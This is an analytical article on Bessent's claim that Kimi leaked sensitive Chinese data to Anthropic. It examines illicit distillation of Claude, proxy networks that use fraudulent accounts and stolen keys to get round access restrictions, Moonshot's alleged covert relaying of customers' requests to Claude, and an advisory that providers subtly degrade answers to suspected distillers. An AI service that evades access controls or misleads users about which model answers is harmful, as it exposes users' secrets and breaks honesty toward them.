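# Bessent's October 2026 claim that the Chinese AI model Kimi passed sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic

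## Kimi, Claude and the dispute over copied models

In an interview published by the news site Axios on 3 October 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Kimi, an AI model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, had sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic, the American company behind the rival model Claude. Brown (2026) reported in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* that Bessent counted this among the developments that had made China realise how powerful the technology is. Brown linked the remark to a threat report Anthropic published in September. 張 (2026) reported in *指中國｢產業蒸餾｣只是偷成果! 美財長：AI模型Kimi洩共軍武器計畫* that Bessent also said the data sometimes included weapons plans of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces.

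Bessent claimed that a Chinese product was sending Chinese data to Anthropic, a San Francisco company that does not sell its models in China. The usual fear about Chinese software is the reverse, that American users' data will end up on servers in China, where the government could get it. Whether data could reach Anthropic this way depends on how people access a model. Bessent made the claim more than seven months into a dispute over whether Moonshot had copied Claude.

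### The companies and their models

Moonshot AI uses the name Kimi for its models and for the app and developer service that provide access to them. Its backers include Alibaba, Tencent and Meituan, and in May 2026 it raised $2 billion at a valuation of more than $20 billion, according to Gordon (2026), in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*. By July, American firms were using its models too. The coding start-up Cursor built its Composer 2 agent partly using Kimi, and the delivery company DoorDash was using Kimi K2.6 for some of its simpler work.

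Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, and other former OpenAI employees founded the company in 2021, according to The Star's *Bessent calls Anthropic’s Mythos a breakthrough in China AI race* (2026). Claude is its family of models, which includes the Opus and Fable lines. In July, Gordon described Claude Fable 5 as the most advanced model then widely available. A related model, Mythos, is reportedly even better at finding software flaws, and Anthropic restricted it to a small number of organisations. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the company does not offer Claude commercially in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere, for national security reasons.

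### Where a request goes

Most people use AI models as hosted services. Someone types a question into the Kimi app, perhaps with a file attached, and the app sends all of it over the internet to Moonshot's servers. Software there adds the company's instructions and the earlier part of the conversation, runs the model on specialised chips, and sends back the resulting text. A business that builds Kimi into its own product does much the same through the developer service, except that a program sends the request.

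Users have to take a model's brand name on trust, because ordinary text carries no reliable sign of which model produced it and the computing happens out of sight. An operator can therefore relay a request, which means forwarding it to another company's model through an account it holds there and returning that model's answer as its own. The user may notice nothing, or only a slight change of style or speed. Relaying exposes the user's secrets to the second company, which receives the whole request, including any document the user pasted in. That company may not know who wrote the request, because it arrives under the operator's account.

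Intermediaries make the path even harder to follow. Anthropic says proxy services resell access to Claude through large numbers of fraudulent accounts. One such network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed AI labs' traffic with requests from unrelated customers.

Kimi is also an open-weight model, which means Moonshot publishes its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model answers. Anyone with enough hardware can run the model on their own machines and disconnect those machines from the internet. Only the software that runs the weights can open a network connection, and whoever runs the model controls that software.

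Running the largest Kimi model, K3, takes serious equipment. Its weights fill 1.56 terabytes (Willison, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, 2026), and Moonshot AI recommends 64 or more accelerators, the chips that run such models, in its launch announcement (*Kimi K3*, 2026). Companies without them must rent chips from a cloud provider or use a hosted service. For the first eleven days, a hosted service was the only option. Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July, when developers could not yet run it themselves (Axios, *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results*, 2026), and released the weights on 27 July (Lv, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, 2026). If Kimi users' data did reach Anthropic, it is much more likely to have gone through a hosted service than a downloaded copy. A downloaded copy would send nothing to Anthropic unless someone had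 set up the software around it to do so.

### Distillation

The dispute between the two companies is about distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. The developer of the weaker "student" model sends a large set of prompts to the stronger "teacher", then adjusts the student's parameters until it gives similar answers. The developer doesn't need access to the teacher's code or weights. It can also use the teacher to write practice tasks or grade the student's attempts at them for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and scored feedback. Step-by-step reasoning is especially valuable because the student can learn from it how to reach an answer. Anthropic says that DeepSeek, another Chinese lab, gave Claude finished answers and asked it to imagine and write out the reasoning behind them.

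Neither side objects to distillation itself. AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run. By the plain definition, they also distil each other's models. Gordon mentions that Thinking Machines, an American lab, used the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model.

Anthropic objects to distillation done at scale, without permission and through accounts that hide who is asking, which it calls "illicit" distillation. It argues that the practice lets a competitor acquire abilities for a fraction of what they cost to develop, and that the resulting model is unlikely to keep the safeguards that stop Claude from helping with, say, a biological weapon. The point about cost is hard to dispute, but the point about safeguards is a prediction that depends on what the competitor does in the rest of training. The complaint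 is also awkward for American AI companies to make, since authors, artists and media organisations are suing them for training on copyrighted work without permission, as CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* observes.

Distillation has to be inferred from patterns of use. Anthropic's example of a distillation prompt is a request for the model to act as an expert data analyst and give insights with complete reasoning. A real analyst might ask for the same thing, but the request becomes suspicious when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

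Distillation alone would not explain what Bessent described. A lab that distils Claude can write its own prompts and has no obvious reason to include weapons plans. Relayed prompts could contain such material because they come from users. The two accusations are easy to confuse because a company might well do both at once, by passing a customer's request to Claude, returning the answer and keeping a copy to train on.

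### The accusations of 2026

Anthropic first publicly accused Moonshot on 23 February. It said three Chinese labs had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (an exchange is one request and its answer). It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. It said Moonshot's requests concentrated on coding, data analysis, computer vision and the skills a model needs to work as an agent, carrying out long tasks with software tools, and that Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning.

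Anthropic named Moonshot because metadata, the technical details that travel with a request, matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Such a match is better evidence than a suspicious traffic pattern. But the records are Anthropic's own, and the post did not include them for others to check. Anthropic also competes with Moonshot and used the same post to argue for American controls on chip exports to China. CyberScoop's *Anthropic accuses Chinese labs of trying to illicitly take Claude’s capabilities* notes that the reporter could not immediately reach the three labs for comment.

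The White House took up the complaint about distillation in April, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). PYMNTS's *US Threatens Sanctions on China Over Alleged AI Model Theft* reports that in June Anthropic accused operators connected to Alibaba of an even larger campaign, with more than 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks.

Moonshot then released Kimi K3, which at 2.8 trillion parameters was the largest open-weight model yet. Moonshot reported that it trailed only Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol overall. It beat Fable on some tests, scoring 88.3 to Fable's 84.6 on Terminal Bench 2.1, which measures work at a computer's command line. It cost $15 per million tokens (word fragments) of output, compared with $50 for Fable. Gordon wrote that analysts had not expected a Chinese model as powerful as Fable until early 2027.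 But Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* reported that within about a week, government testers in Britain and the United States had jointly judged K3's cyber capabilities to be significantly below those of other frontier models.

Bessent entered the dispute on Fox Business on 21 July. According to MeriTalk, he said that American officials were finding "watermarks" of American language models on many Chinese models, and that the United States could impose sanctions on companies that stole from American ones. In the technical sense, a watermark is a pattern that a developer deliberately plants in a model's output to recognise it later. Bessent gave no example in those remarks and may have been using the word loosely. He also described distillation loosely, speaking of attempts to reconstruct the models' code, which distillation does not recover. He spoke of "hundreds of millions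 of hits" on American models. Anthropic's two public counts came to about 45 million exchanges, though Bessent was speaking of all the American companies together.

A Treasury secretary has no formal responsibility for AI testing. Bessent became concerned about AI partly because banks feared an outage in the payment system, according to *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries* (Mueller, 2026). He told the White House chief of staff that he was worried about what Mythos could do to the financial sector, and Amazon brought him its own concerns about Anthropic's safety. The national cyber director thought the Treasury had become too involved, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*. By July, Bessent was also due to represent the United States in AI talks with China that September.

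The charge became specific on 22 July, when Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, wrote on X that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3. He added that Moonshot had acquired servers with advanced Nvidia chips and used them in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models" (quoted by Chiacu for Reuters). Chow (2026) noted in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* that Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable's outputs had gone into K3. AI researchers disagreed over whether the two models' release dates left Moonshot enough time to collect Fable's answers and train on them, which it would have had to do before the middle of July. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusation in a statement translated in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*.

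Bessent also wrote on X that week that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" where Chinese firms' covert distillation crossed into theft. The Entity List is the Commerce Department's trade blacklist, and Americans would in effect need a licence to use a listed company's models. The Standard's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable* took the post to mean that he was considering both measures against Moonshot. An administration official told Schwartz, in *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies’ Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations*, that discussions about listing Moonshot were preliminary, although the Commerce Department had opened a formal investigation into Chinese firms' access to American chips.

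On 8 September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accused Moonshot and five other firms of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* noted that this phrase is cautious, because it alleges that Beijing knew of the campaigns but not that it ordered them. The three US security agencies accepted that distillation is a legitimate research technique. They also advised American companies to subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. The Next Web objected that a customer wrongly suspected would then get worse answers with no way of knowing.

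The agencies went further than Kratsios had in their claims about Moonshot. They said its campaign had begun by mid-2025 at the latest, listed 18 American models it had used, and said it had taken "significant" Fable 5 data to train K3 and GPT-4o data to train the earlier K2. They did not explain in the passage how they established this, which makes the claims hard to verify. Their broader claim, that distillation is the core of these companies' development work, is even harder to judge from outside. Moonshot credits K3's gains in efficiency to a new architecture and to "refined training and data recipes", and a data recipe could include another model's answers. Like the July accusations, the agencies' case against Moonshot concerns what the company took from American models. They did not allege in the passage that Kimi users' own data had gone to Anthropic.

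## What Bessent said in October 2026

Bessent made the claim in a video interview with Mike Allen on *The Axios Show*. The interview took place on Friday 2 October, according to International Business Times' *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (2026), and Axios put the video online the next day with Brown's article. The interview contains his only known statement that month that Kimi had sent data to Anthropic. There is no known transcript, so the written record of his words consists of a short clip, an English paraphrase and two reports in Chinese.

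Kimi was a small part of the conversation. Bessent also said he doubted that AI investment is a bubble, because companies with plenty of cash, such as Microsoft and Google, are paying for much of it. He said the United States must not lose its lead to China, because it would then lose leverage in negotiations. He also said that AI executives who warn they could lose control of their own systems should slow down, and compared them to Hannibal Lecter.

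Bessent made the remarks about Kimi while talking about China. He had discussed AI safety with the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, before President Xi Jinping's state visit in September. Bessent told Allen that the Chinese "didn't realize how powerful their open source models are", and cited Kimi as one of the things that had changed their minds.

### The wording

Brown paraphrased Bessent as pointing to an incident in which Kimi sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic. Brown quoted him directly only on the consequence, saying this was one development that had "made the Chinese realize that this is a very powerful technology." The phrase "sensitive Chinese data" is therefore Brown's, and Bessent may have said something narrower or vaguer.

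Two days later, 張 gave a narrower account of Bessent's remarks in an article for the Taiwanese news site Newtalk. Roughly translated, 張 reported Bessent as saying that Kimi sent data back, which was very helpful, and sometimes also sent PLA weapons plans to Anthropic, so the Chinese side came to understand that this was powerful technology. 張 is the only known source for the weapons remark and did not present it as a direct quotation.

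Brown's direct quotations give some idea of how closely 張 followed the interview, and so how far 張's account can be relied on. Brown quoted Bessent as saying that Chinese models were 80% or 90% as powerful as American ones and had no guardrails, and that the Chinese did not know the strength of their open-source models. 張 reported the same points, with the same figures. But where Brown mentioned cyber threats from non-state actors, 張 wrote of "virtual" ones, which looks like a mistranslation. Bessent very probably did say something about Chinese weapons, since a reporter who followed the rest of the interview this closely is unlikely to have made it up.

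His exact words are less clear, because the Chinese word that 張 used, 計畫, can mean a plan, a programme or a project. Plans for a weapon might be engineering drawings, while material about a weapons programme might be a budget or a delivery schedule, which would usually be much less damaging to lose.

張 was also inconsistent about what Bessent had called public information. The report's opening paragraph applies that phrase to the weapons plans. In a more detailed account of the interview further down, the phrase follows the remark that Kimi thinks it is Claude, and comes before any mention of the data or the weapons plans. The later placement is more likely to be right, because reporters compress in an opening paragraph. If Bessent meant that the weapons plans were public knowledge, a published document should mention them. If he meant only that it was public that Kimi calls itself Claude,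 he may have got the weapons detail from a private briefing, which outsiders could not look up.

The wording of the Claude remark is better documented. In a clip that Axios posted, Bessent says that Kimi "thinks she is Claude". He added that Kimi will tell you it is Claude, according to *美财长污蔑中国AI模型窃取美国模型* (2026), from the Chinese news site 观察者网 (Guancha), and 張 has nearly the same line. 观察者网 left out the data and the weapons plans, and Brown left out the Claude remark and the charge of theft, so their articles give quite different accounts of what Bessent said about Kimi.

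The accounts also differ on how often the data leaked. Brown wrote of an incident, while 張 wrote that Kimi sometimes sent weapons plans. A single leak could be one customer's mistake or one badly configured system, but repeated leaks would more likely come from how the service was built.

Both reporters described Kimi as the sender, which is misleading if taken literally, since any data would have travelled through the software around the model. Bessent's reported words about Kimi are consistent with a company forwarding its customers' requests to a better model. He did not say, in the reported remarks, that Kimi sent files abroad on its own initiative, though a listener might infer this, especially since he also mentioned uncontrolled AI agents as a subject of his talks with He.

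張 added to the confusion by putting the Chinese word for distillation in brackets after the phrase about sending data back, although in distillation the valuable material travels the other way. The bracketed word looks like the reporter's explanatory note. Bessent himself may also have confused distillation with sending data back, since he moved from one to the other within a few sentences and had described distillation loosely before.

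### Five assertions

Put together, the accounts contain five assertions:

1. Chinese companies steal from American ones through distillation.
2. Kimi takes itself for Claude.
3. Sensitive Chinese data reached Anthropic through Kimi.
4. Some of that data was military.
5. This changed Beijing's view of AI.

Bessent had made the charge of theft before. In July he made it conditionally ("if we see") on Fox Business, SiliconANGLE reported. By mid-September he had dropped the condition, telling the House Financial Services Committee that distillation was a polite scientific word for stealing, according to 观察者网's *美财长放话：这是反制中国的一种方式* (2026). He also described it as an area in which Washington could push back against Beijing. In that account of the hearing, he complained only about what Chinese models take from American ones. The claim that Chinese data had gone to an American company seems to have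 been added in October.

Proving the factual part of the theft charge would require showing that a Chinese company collected an American model's answers and then trained on them. Collection is easier to show than training. *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China* (Revell, 2026) reports that Bessent told Congress that Chinese firms distil from closed American models, whose owners keep the weights private. Outsiders can normally reach such models only through a hosted service, where their requests leave records. Evidence of how the answers were used afterwards is visible mainly to the company that received them. Whether the practice counts as stealing is a separate question about contracts and property.

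Anyone can check whether Kimi calls itself Claude by asking it, preferably many times and in several languages. If it does, the answers alone would not show why.

Proving the claim about sensitive data would require traffic records. They would have to show that requests reached Anthropic, that those requests were linked to Kimi, and that they contained information their writers would have wanted to keep private. Anthropic has the records at its end. If Moonshot's service forwarded the requests, Moonshot should have matching records and could use them to confirm or rebut the claim. "Sensitive" could describe a patient's medical history, a company's unreleased code or a state secret, and only the last would obviously alarm a government.

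The military part of the claim is harder to establish, because someone would have to read the requests and judge whether the material was genuine. A prompt full of missile specifications might come from an engineer at a Chinese arms maker or from a hobbyist who had copied them out of a magazine. Anthropic could see the text of the prompt, but it would need a further clue, such as an internal document number or unpublished details, to tell which. A claim about PLA weapons plans therefore includes a judgement by whoever read the requests, and Bessent did not identify that person.

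Bessent is a more reliable source on the change in Beijing's view than on the rest. He told the House committee that he handled the AI relationship with China, and he had discussed the subject directly with He. He could have heard for himself that Chinese officials were worried, but presumably knew about the data only from what others had told him. He also had an interest in describing them as worried, because he was about to propose a process for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents, and the proposal looks more achievable if Beijing has just been alarmed.

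張 reported him as saying that the Chinese had woken up in the past 60 days, which dates the change to about the beginning of August. Moonshot had released the weights of Kimi K3 days earlier, and the same two months included the American security agencies' advisory on distillation and the preparations for Xi's visit. Beijing therefore had plenty of other reasons to think harder about AI. Brown's wording allows for those reasons because it presents the Kimi incident as one development among others, while 張's version presents it as the only cause.

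Most of these claims could be true or false independently. The theft charge could be true even if no customer data leaked, and a service could have relayed requests to Claude without anyone training a model on the answers. Only the military claim depends on another being true, because weapons plans could not have reached Anthropic through Kimi unless some Chinese data had. Beijing could have been alarmed even without a leak, as long as Chinese officials believed there had been one.

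### What he left out

Bessent does not give a date for the leak, an amount of data, the name of anyone exposed or a source for the claim in any of these accounts. The 60 days refer to the change in Beijing's attitude, and the closest thing to a quantity is the word "sometimes" in 張's report.

A date would help show whether a downloaded copy of K3 could have been involved. The amount matters because a few sensitive documents among millions of ordinary requests would be an embarrassment, while a steady flow would be an intelligence windfall. It also matters who entered the data. A PLA unit that typed weapons plans into a commercial chatbot would have a serious discipline problem whichever company's model answered, but a private contractor might have done so without the PLA knowing.

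Bessent is also not reported to have said whether anyone in the American government had seen the plans. It would matter considerably to Beijing whether an American intelligence agency had a copy of the Chinese military material or an American company had only come across it in its records.

Bessent's claim may have come from the September threat report that Brown linked to, which covers Kimi requests that reached Claude. But Axios added the link, and Brown did not quote Bessent as citing the report. If Bessent was summarising it, his claim is only as reliable as Anthropic's records and does not independently confirm them. If he had separate information from American intelligence, he has not disclosed it.

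## Anthropic's records of Kimi requests sent to Claude

Brown linked to Anthropic's threat report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published on 10 September. It is 154 pages long, according to The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*. Most of it concerns people who misused Claude directly, such as Russian spies and a studio that ran fake dating profiles. The last chapter covers distillation by seven Chinese labs, including Moonshot, whose case has the code GTG-16002.

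In February Anthropic accused Moonshot of copying Claude. In September it also accused Moonshot of passing customers' requests to Claude and presenting the answers as Kimi's. The September accusation is the closest thing to public evidence for Bessent's claim about Chinese data.

### The path of a request

Customers' requests to Kimi went to Moonshot. Anthropic says Moonshot forwarded some of them to Claude instead of running a Kimi model on them.

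Moonshot could not buy access openly, so it used a proxy service. Anthropic says these services open accounts in bulk under false identities, pay with fake or stolen cards, and often use access keys stolen from legitimate customers. Each forwarded request reached Anthropic under one of these accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Claude's Opus models wrote the great majority of the answers, which Moonshot showed to its customers as Kimi's.

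Moonshot also saved at least some of the exchanges and used them to train its own models, according to Anthropic. Customers' real tasks are useful for training because a lab's staff would struggle to invent so many varied ones. Relaying the requests may not have cost much. Three US security agencies said in September's advisory that proxies were reselling access at a fraction of the official price, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

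The relayed requests went mostly to Opus, so the case adds little to the White House's accusation about Fable and Kimi K3, which Semafor's *US says China’s Moonshot stole from Anthropic* (2026) reported in July.

### What the numbers count

Anthropic says Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 customer requests in one ten-day period. Anthropic does not give the dates, and it calls this "one instance", so there may have been others.

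The proxy network that carried these requests had 5,380 fraudulent accounts. If the requests were spread evenly, each account sent about 56 in ten days, or five or six a day. An ordinary user could send that many, which is presumably why the network had so many accounts.

Every new message in a conversation produces another request, and a coding agent can send dozens during a single task, so the 300,000 requests might have come from a few thousand busy customers or from a much larger number of occasional ones. Anthropic does not say how many customers there were, what share of Kimi's traffic Moonshot relayed, or whether the requests came from the app or the developer service.

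Anthropic also attributes more than 23 million exchanges to Moonshot between May and July. This figure covers Moonshot's whole distillation campaign, which Anthropic says included collecting Claude's reasoning by means other than relaying customer requests. Some of the exchanges may also have been prompts written by Moonshot's own staff or software. If Moonshot had relayed requests at the ten-day rate for all three months, the total would have been about 2.8 million, or roughly 12% of the 23 million. The true share could be much higher or lower, because nobody outside the two companies knows whether those ten days were typical.

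### The two exposed customers

Anthropic describes two customers whose relayed requests contained sensitive information. It gives them as examples, so there were presumably more.

Anthropic judged that one Kimi user was likely affiliated with the PLA. This user loaded data about one person from an archive of surveillance-camera recordings and asked Kimi whether that person was behaving abnormally. The data included video from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. Some stood outside PLA facilities, and others outside a major state-owned enterprise and institutes affiliated with China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, a state-owned defence electronics company.

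A foreign intelligence service could use this material to learn where the cameras are, how well they can follow someone across a city, and whom their operators are interested in. The pictures themselves may be less revealing, because a camera outside a military building mostly records what any passer-by could see.

The other customer was an engineer building an internal system for a major state-owned enterprise. The engineer's requests contained internal code and live credentials (passwords and keys that still work) from several large Chinese companies, including well-known technology firms. This may well have been the more dangerous leak, because anyone who has the credentials can get into the systems they protect until the owners change them.

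Anthropic could not look these people up, so it must have identified them mainly from what they sent. Source code often contains a company's name, and a request for help can reveal a lot about the writer's job. But Anthropic does not explain why it thought the first customer was probably affiliated with the PLA, or how it knew that the second customer's credentials were live.

Anthropic writes that the engineer had no way of knowing that the requests were going to Claude, but it also admits that it does not know whether Moonshot notified customers about the rerouting. These two statements are hard to reconcile. A notice in Moonshot's terms would weaken the charge of deception, as well as Anthropic's argument that such practices are probably inconsistent with privacy laws and the labs' own terms of service. It would not have made the leak less serious for China.

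### DeepSeek and Xiaomi

Anthropic also accuses DeepSeek of relaying requests, but more selectively. It says DeepSeek looked for customers using its models through other companies' coding tools, including Anthropic's Claude Code, and forwarded some of their requests to Opus. The relayed material included the specifications and strategic aims of a Chinese technology company's flagship AI programme, requests from engineers building a case-management system for a Chinese city's police, and live credentials for a Russian government database. The credentials came from an IT operator working with data from an agency associated with Russia's defence ministry.

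Xiaomi, by contrast, answered customers with its own MiMo models, saved the conversations and later replayed them to Claude to produce training data. These customers got answers from the model they had chosen, but their text still reached Anthropic.

| Lab | Did customers receive Claude's answers? | Exchanges Anthropic attributes to the lab | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Yes | Over 23 million | May to July |
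| DeepSeek | Yes, some users of outside coding tools | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Xiaomi | No | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

The Xiaomi traffic contained names, contact details and company data from hundreds of customers, in at least a dozen languages. Many of these customers had reached Xiaomi's models through routing services popular in the United States and Europe, which let customers choose among many companies' models. Anthropic repeats these details in a general passage about all three labs, but they match its Xiaomi case so closely that they are little evidence of who was using Kimi.

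In its case descriptions, Anthropic describes only Moonshot and DeepSeek as giving customers Claude's answers. Alibaba's campaign was by far the largest, at more than 151 million exchanges, but Anthropic does not accuse Alibaba of sending its customers' requests to Claude. Some press accounts made the practice sound more widespread. Stan (2026) wrote in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* that Anthropic had accused all seven labs of relaying customer requests.

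### How strong Anthropic's evidence is

Anthropic could count and read the requests because they arrived on its servers. It could not observe Moonshot's internal operations, so it had to infer who forwarded the requests, what the customers saw and what Moonshot did with its copies.

Anthropic could have used follow-up questions to tell whether customers saw Claude's answers. When a customer asked one, the conversation sent to Anthropic would have included Claude's previous answer, and a customer who was plainly responding to that answer must have seen it. Anthropic had the records to check this, but does not say whether it did.

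Tying the traffic to Moonshot is harder. Anthropic says it uses metadata and signs of irregular activity to find proxy accounts, then tries to work out which organisation is behind them. It attributes the campaigns to particular labs with "high confidence". In February it said that metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, but it mentions no comparable match in its September account of the Moonshot case.

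The proxy accounts alone cannot show whether a request came from Moonshot, because several labs may use the same ones. Anthropic found that some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. The text of the requests might be better evidence, since the instructions Moonshot's service adds could name Kimi. But requests from an unrelated reseller that advertised Kimi and secretly supplied Claude might look similar.

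Such a reseller would be giving customers a more expensive model than the one they had paid for. That makes little commercial sense unless it wanted to sell the transcripts, which Anthropic says some resellers do. Anthropic also says it found that Moonshot had used the relayed exchanges in its own training. If that is right, an unrelated reseller is a much less likely explanation. The attribution to Moonshot is probably correct, but readers have to trust Anthropic, a rival of Moonshot, for the decisive step.

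Anthropic has some good reasons not to publish everything. The raw requests contain other people's secrets, and a full account of its detection methods would help the labs evade them. Anthropic could still let an independent investigator examine a sample of the requests and the records that link them to Moonshot.

### Outside corroboration

In their advisory two days earlier, the three security agencies had described the same kind of proxy services, calling them "transfer stations". According to SecureWorld, the agencies also described central systems that route requests across several models and providers, and software that automatically removes identifying metadata. A company could easily relay its customers' requests through such a system. In SecureWorld's detailed account, however, the agencies describe the extraction of training data and do not mention customers' requests being passed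 on.

The advisory may not be fully independent of Anthropic either. The agencies cited industry disclosures about proxy networks running tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts at once, which closely resemble what Anthropic had published in February. The traffic they described is also hard to attribute. The Next Web reported that requests went through cloud providers and other intermediaries that strip out identifying metadata, the evidence Anthropic had relied on when it first named Moonshot.

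News coverage of the September report did not test the relaying claim. Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) attributed it to Anthropic and added "allegedly". CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* mentioned the surveillance footage, also based on Anthropic's account. These articles show that the claim was widely known by the time Bessent spoke, but they add no evidence that it is true.

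China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, is better placed to check. The Information, citing people with knowledge of the matter, reported that the regulator was investigating Moonshot and DeepSeek over the alleged leaks. According to Stan, it had summoned all seven labs, then focused on these two because of the examples in Anthropic's report. Officials had questioned staff at both companies, but as of 22 September the investigation was still open and the regulator had not decided on any penalty.

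Alibaba had the largest campaign in Anthropic's report but was not the focus of the investigation, which suggests that the regulator cared more about leaked Chinese data than about copying from an American company. The Russian state news agency Sputnik, summarising Western reports, said officials feared that military, police and corporate data had been exposed to the Americans. All three kinds of data appear in Anthropic's published examples, so this fear could have come straight from the report. A careful regulator would investigate such an allegation whether or not it was true, so a finding based on Moonshot's own records would be much stronger evidence than the existence of an investigation.

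### What happened to the data

Moonshot, the proxy service and Anthropic could each have a copy of a relayed request. Anthropic says Moonshot kept some of the exchanges for training. It also says proxy operators often save users' conversations without their knowledge or consent, and that some sell them to AI labs. Anthropic does not say whether the operator Moonshot used did this. If it did, the Chengdu camera data and the engineer's credentials may have gone to buyers whom neither Moonshot nor Anthropic could identify.

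Anthropic's investigators evidently examined its copy of the data closely enough to describe the cameras and recognise the credentials. In its account of the case, Anthropic does not say whether it then deleted the data or warned the companies whose credentials had leaked.

Anthropic also does not say whether it gave any of the material to the American government. In the report's introduction, it says that it shared intelligence from its cases with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate". For the Moonshot case, that could mean a list of fraudulent accounts and a description of how the proxies worked, or it could include what the customers had written. Basu (2026), in *Anthropic report*, remarked that AI labs were becoming "unlikely intelligence agencies", because their models give them an early view of what hostile users are doing. When requests are relayed to Claude, Anthropic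 can also see the activity of people who never chose to use an American model.

### Bessent's data claim against the report

Bessent's claim that sensitive Chinese data reached Anthropic through Kimi fits the report well. Anthropic describes requests that reached its servers, links them to Kimi's customers and gives two examples that most governments would consider sensitive. If Anthropic has identified Moonshot correctly, the claim is true in substance. The scale of the relaying also fits 張's version, in which Kimi "sometimes" sent such material, better than Brown's, which describes a single incident.

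Moonshot's service, rather than the Kimi model, forwarded the requests. According to Anthropic, Kimi did not process them because Claude answered in its place. The case is therefore not evidence that an AI model chose to leak secrets.

The claim that some of the data was military has partial support. A user with likely PLA links uploaded surveillance data, and some of the cameras stood outside PLA facilities. That is military material in a loose sense, but 張 reported that Bessent described a weapons plan, and neither of Anthropic's Moonshot examples involves weapons.

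Chinese weapons work does appear in a separate chapter of the report, on conventional weapons. Three of the chapter's six cases are from China, two are from Russia and one is from Yemen. Anthropic describes all six as direct use of Claude, and none as having come through Kimi or Moonshot.

Two of the Chinese cases could fairly be called weapons plans. In one, a user drafted a specification for a system that aims and times a weapon against incoming torpedoes, and a technical proposal of more than 200 pages. Anthropic judged that the user was associated with a Chinese defence manufacturer and that the proposal was meant for the PLA Navy. In the other, a researcher built about 16 software modules for jamming radar and suppressing air defences, and partway through changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. Anthropic found links between this researcher and PLA research institutions,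 including the Academy of Military Sciences. The researcher also ran another AI model, which Anthropic does not name, on an internal network.

In the third Chinese case, a user who claimed to edit a defence intelligence publication collected public information about foreign microwave weapons and their suppliers, then used Claude to draft briefings for senior Chinese officials.

Bessent, or whoever briefed him, most likely conflated separate chapters of the report. It describes Chinese data that reached Anthropic through Kimi and Chinese weapons documents that reached Anthropic directly, which would be easy to remember as one story. Some of the coverage could have led readers to the same mistake. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude* combined the Taiwan software, the torpedo specification and Alibaba's distillation in a single headline. The Next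 Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* mentioned the Russian defence credentials shortly after describing Moonshot's relaying, without saying that they came from the DeepSeek case.

The people described in the weapons chapter chose to use Claude, and at least some tried to hide what they were doing. China could deal with them by enforcing its own rules about foreign services. But a rule against American models would not have protected Kimi's customers, because they thought they were using a Chinese product.

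Bessent may still have known something that Anthropic did not publish. The two Moonshot examples are only a selection, and Anthropic could have found weapons documents among the other relayed requests and told the government privately. But it publicly described the torpedo proposal and the Taiwan software, so it would have had little obvious reason to withhold a similar case that also strengthened its complaint against Moonshot.

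## Why Kimi sometimes says it is Claude

Bessent's remark that Kimi "thinks she is Claude" is accurate for several versions of the model. Users had noticed this months before the interview. AI Productivity's *Kimi Identifies Itself as Claude When Asked What It Is* describes a chat log in which someone typed "hello, what are you" and Kimi answered "I'm Claude". But one log can't show how often this happens, and it may omit instructions the model received before the question. Several researchers have since measured the frequency.

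### How often it happens

*Some models don't identify with their official name* covers 102 models, 38 of which gave another model's name in reply to at least one prompt. Kimi K2.5 had the second-highest rate, at 39%. It introduced itself as Claude even in reply to "hi".

A larger survey, *Who do LLMs self identify as*, asked 190 models eight short questions, such as "Who are you?", in eight languages. Each question was asked five times per language, for a total of 320 answers per model. The tester gave the models no instructions and excluded services that seemed to add hidden ones. About 8% of all answers contained a wrong name, though the median model got its name wrong less than 1% of the time. Kimi K2, K2-0905 and K2.5 were unusually consistent in their wrong answers, naming Claude in roughly 95% to 100% of them.

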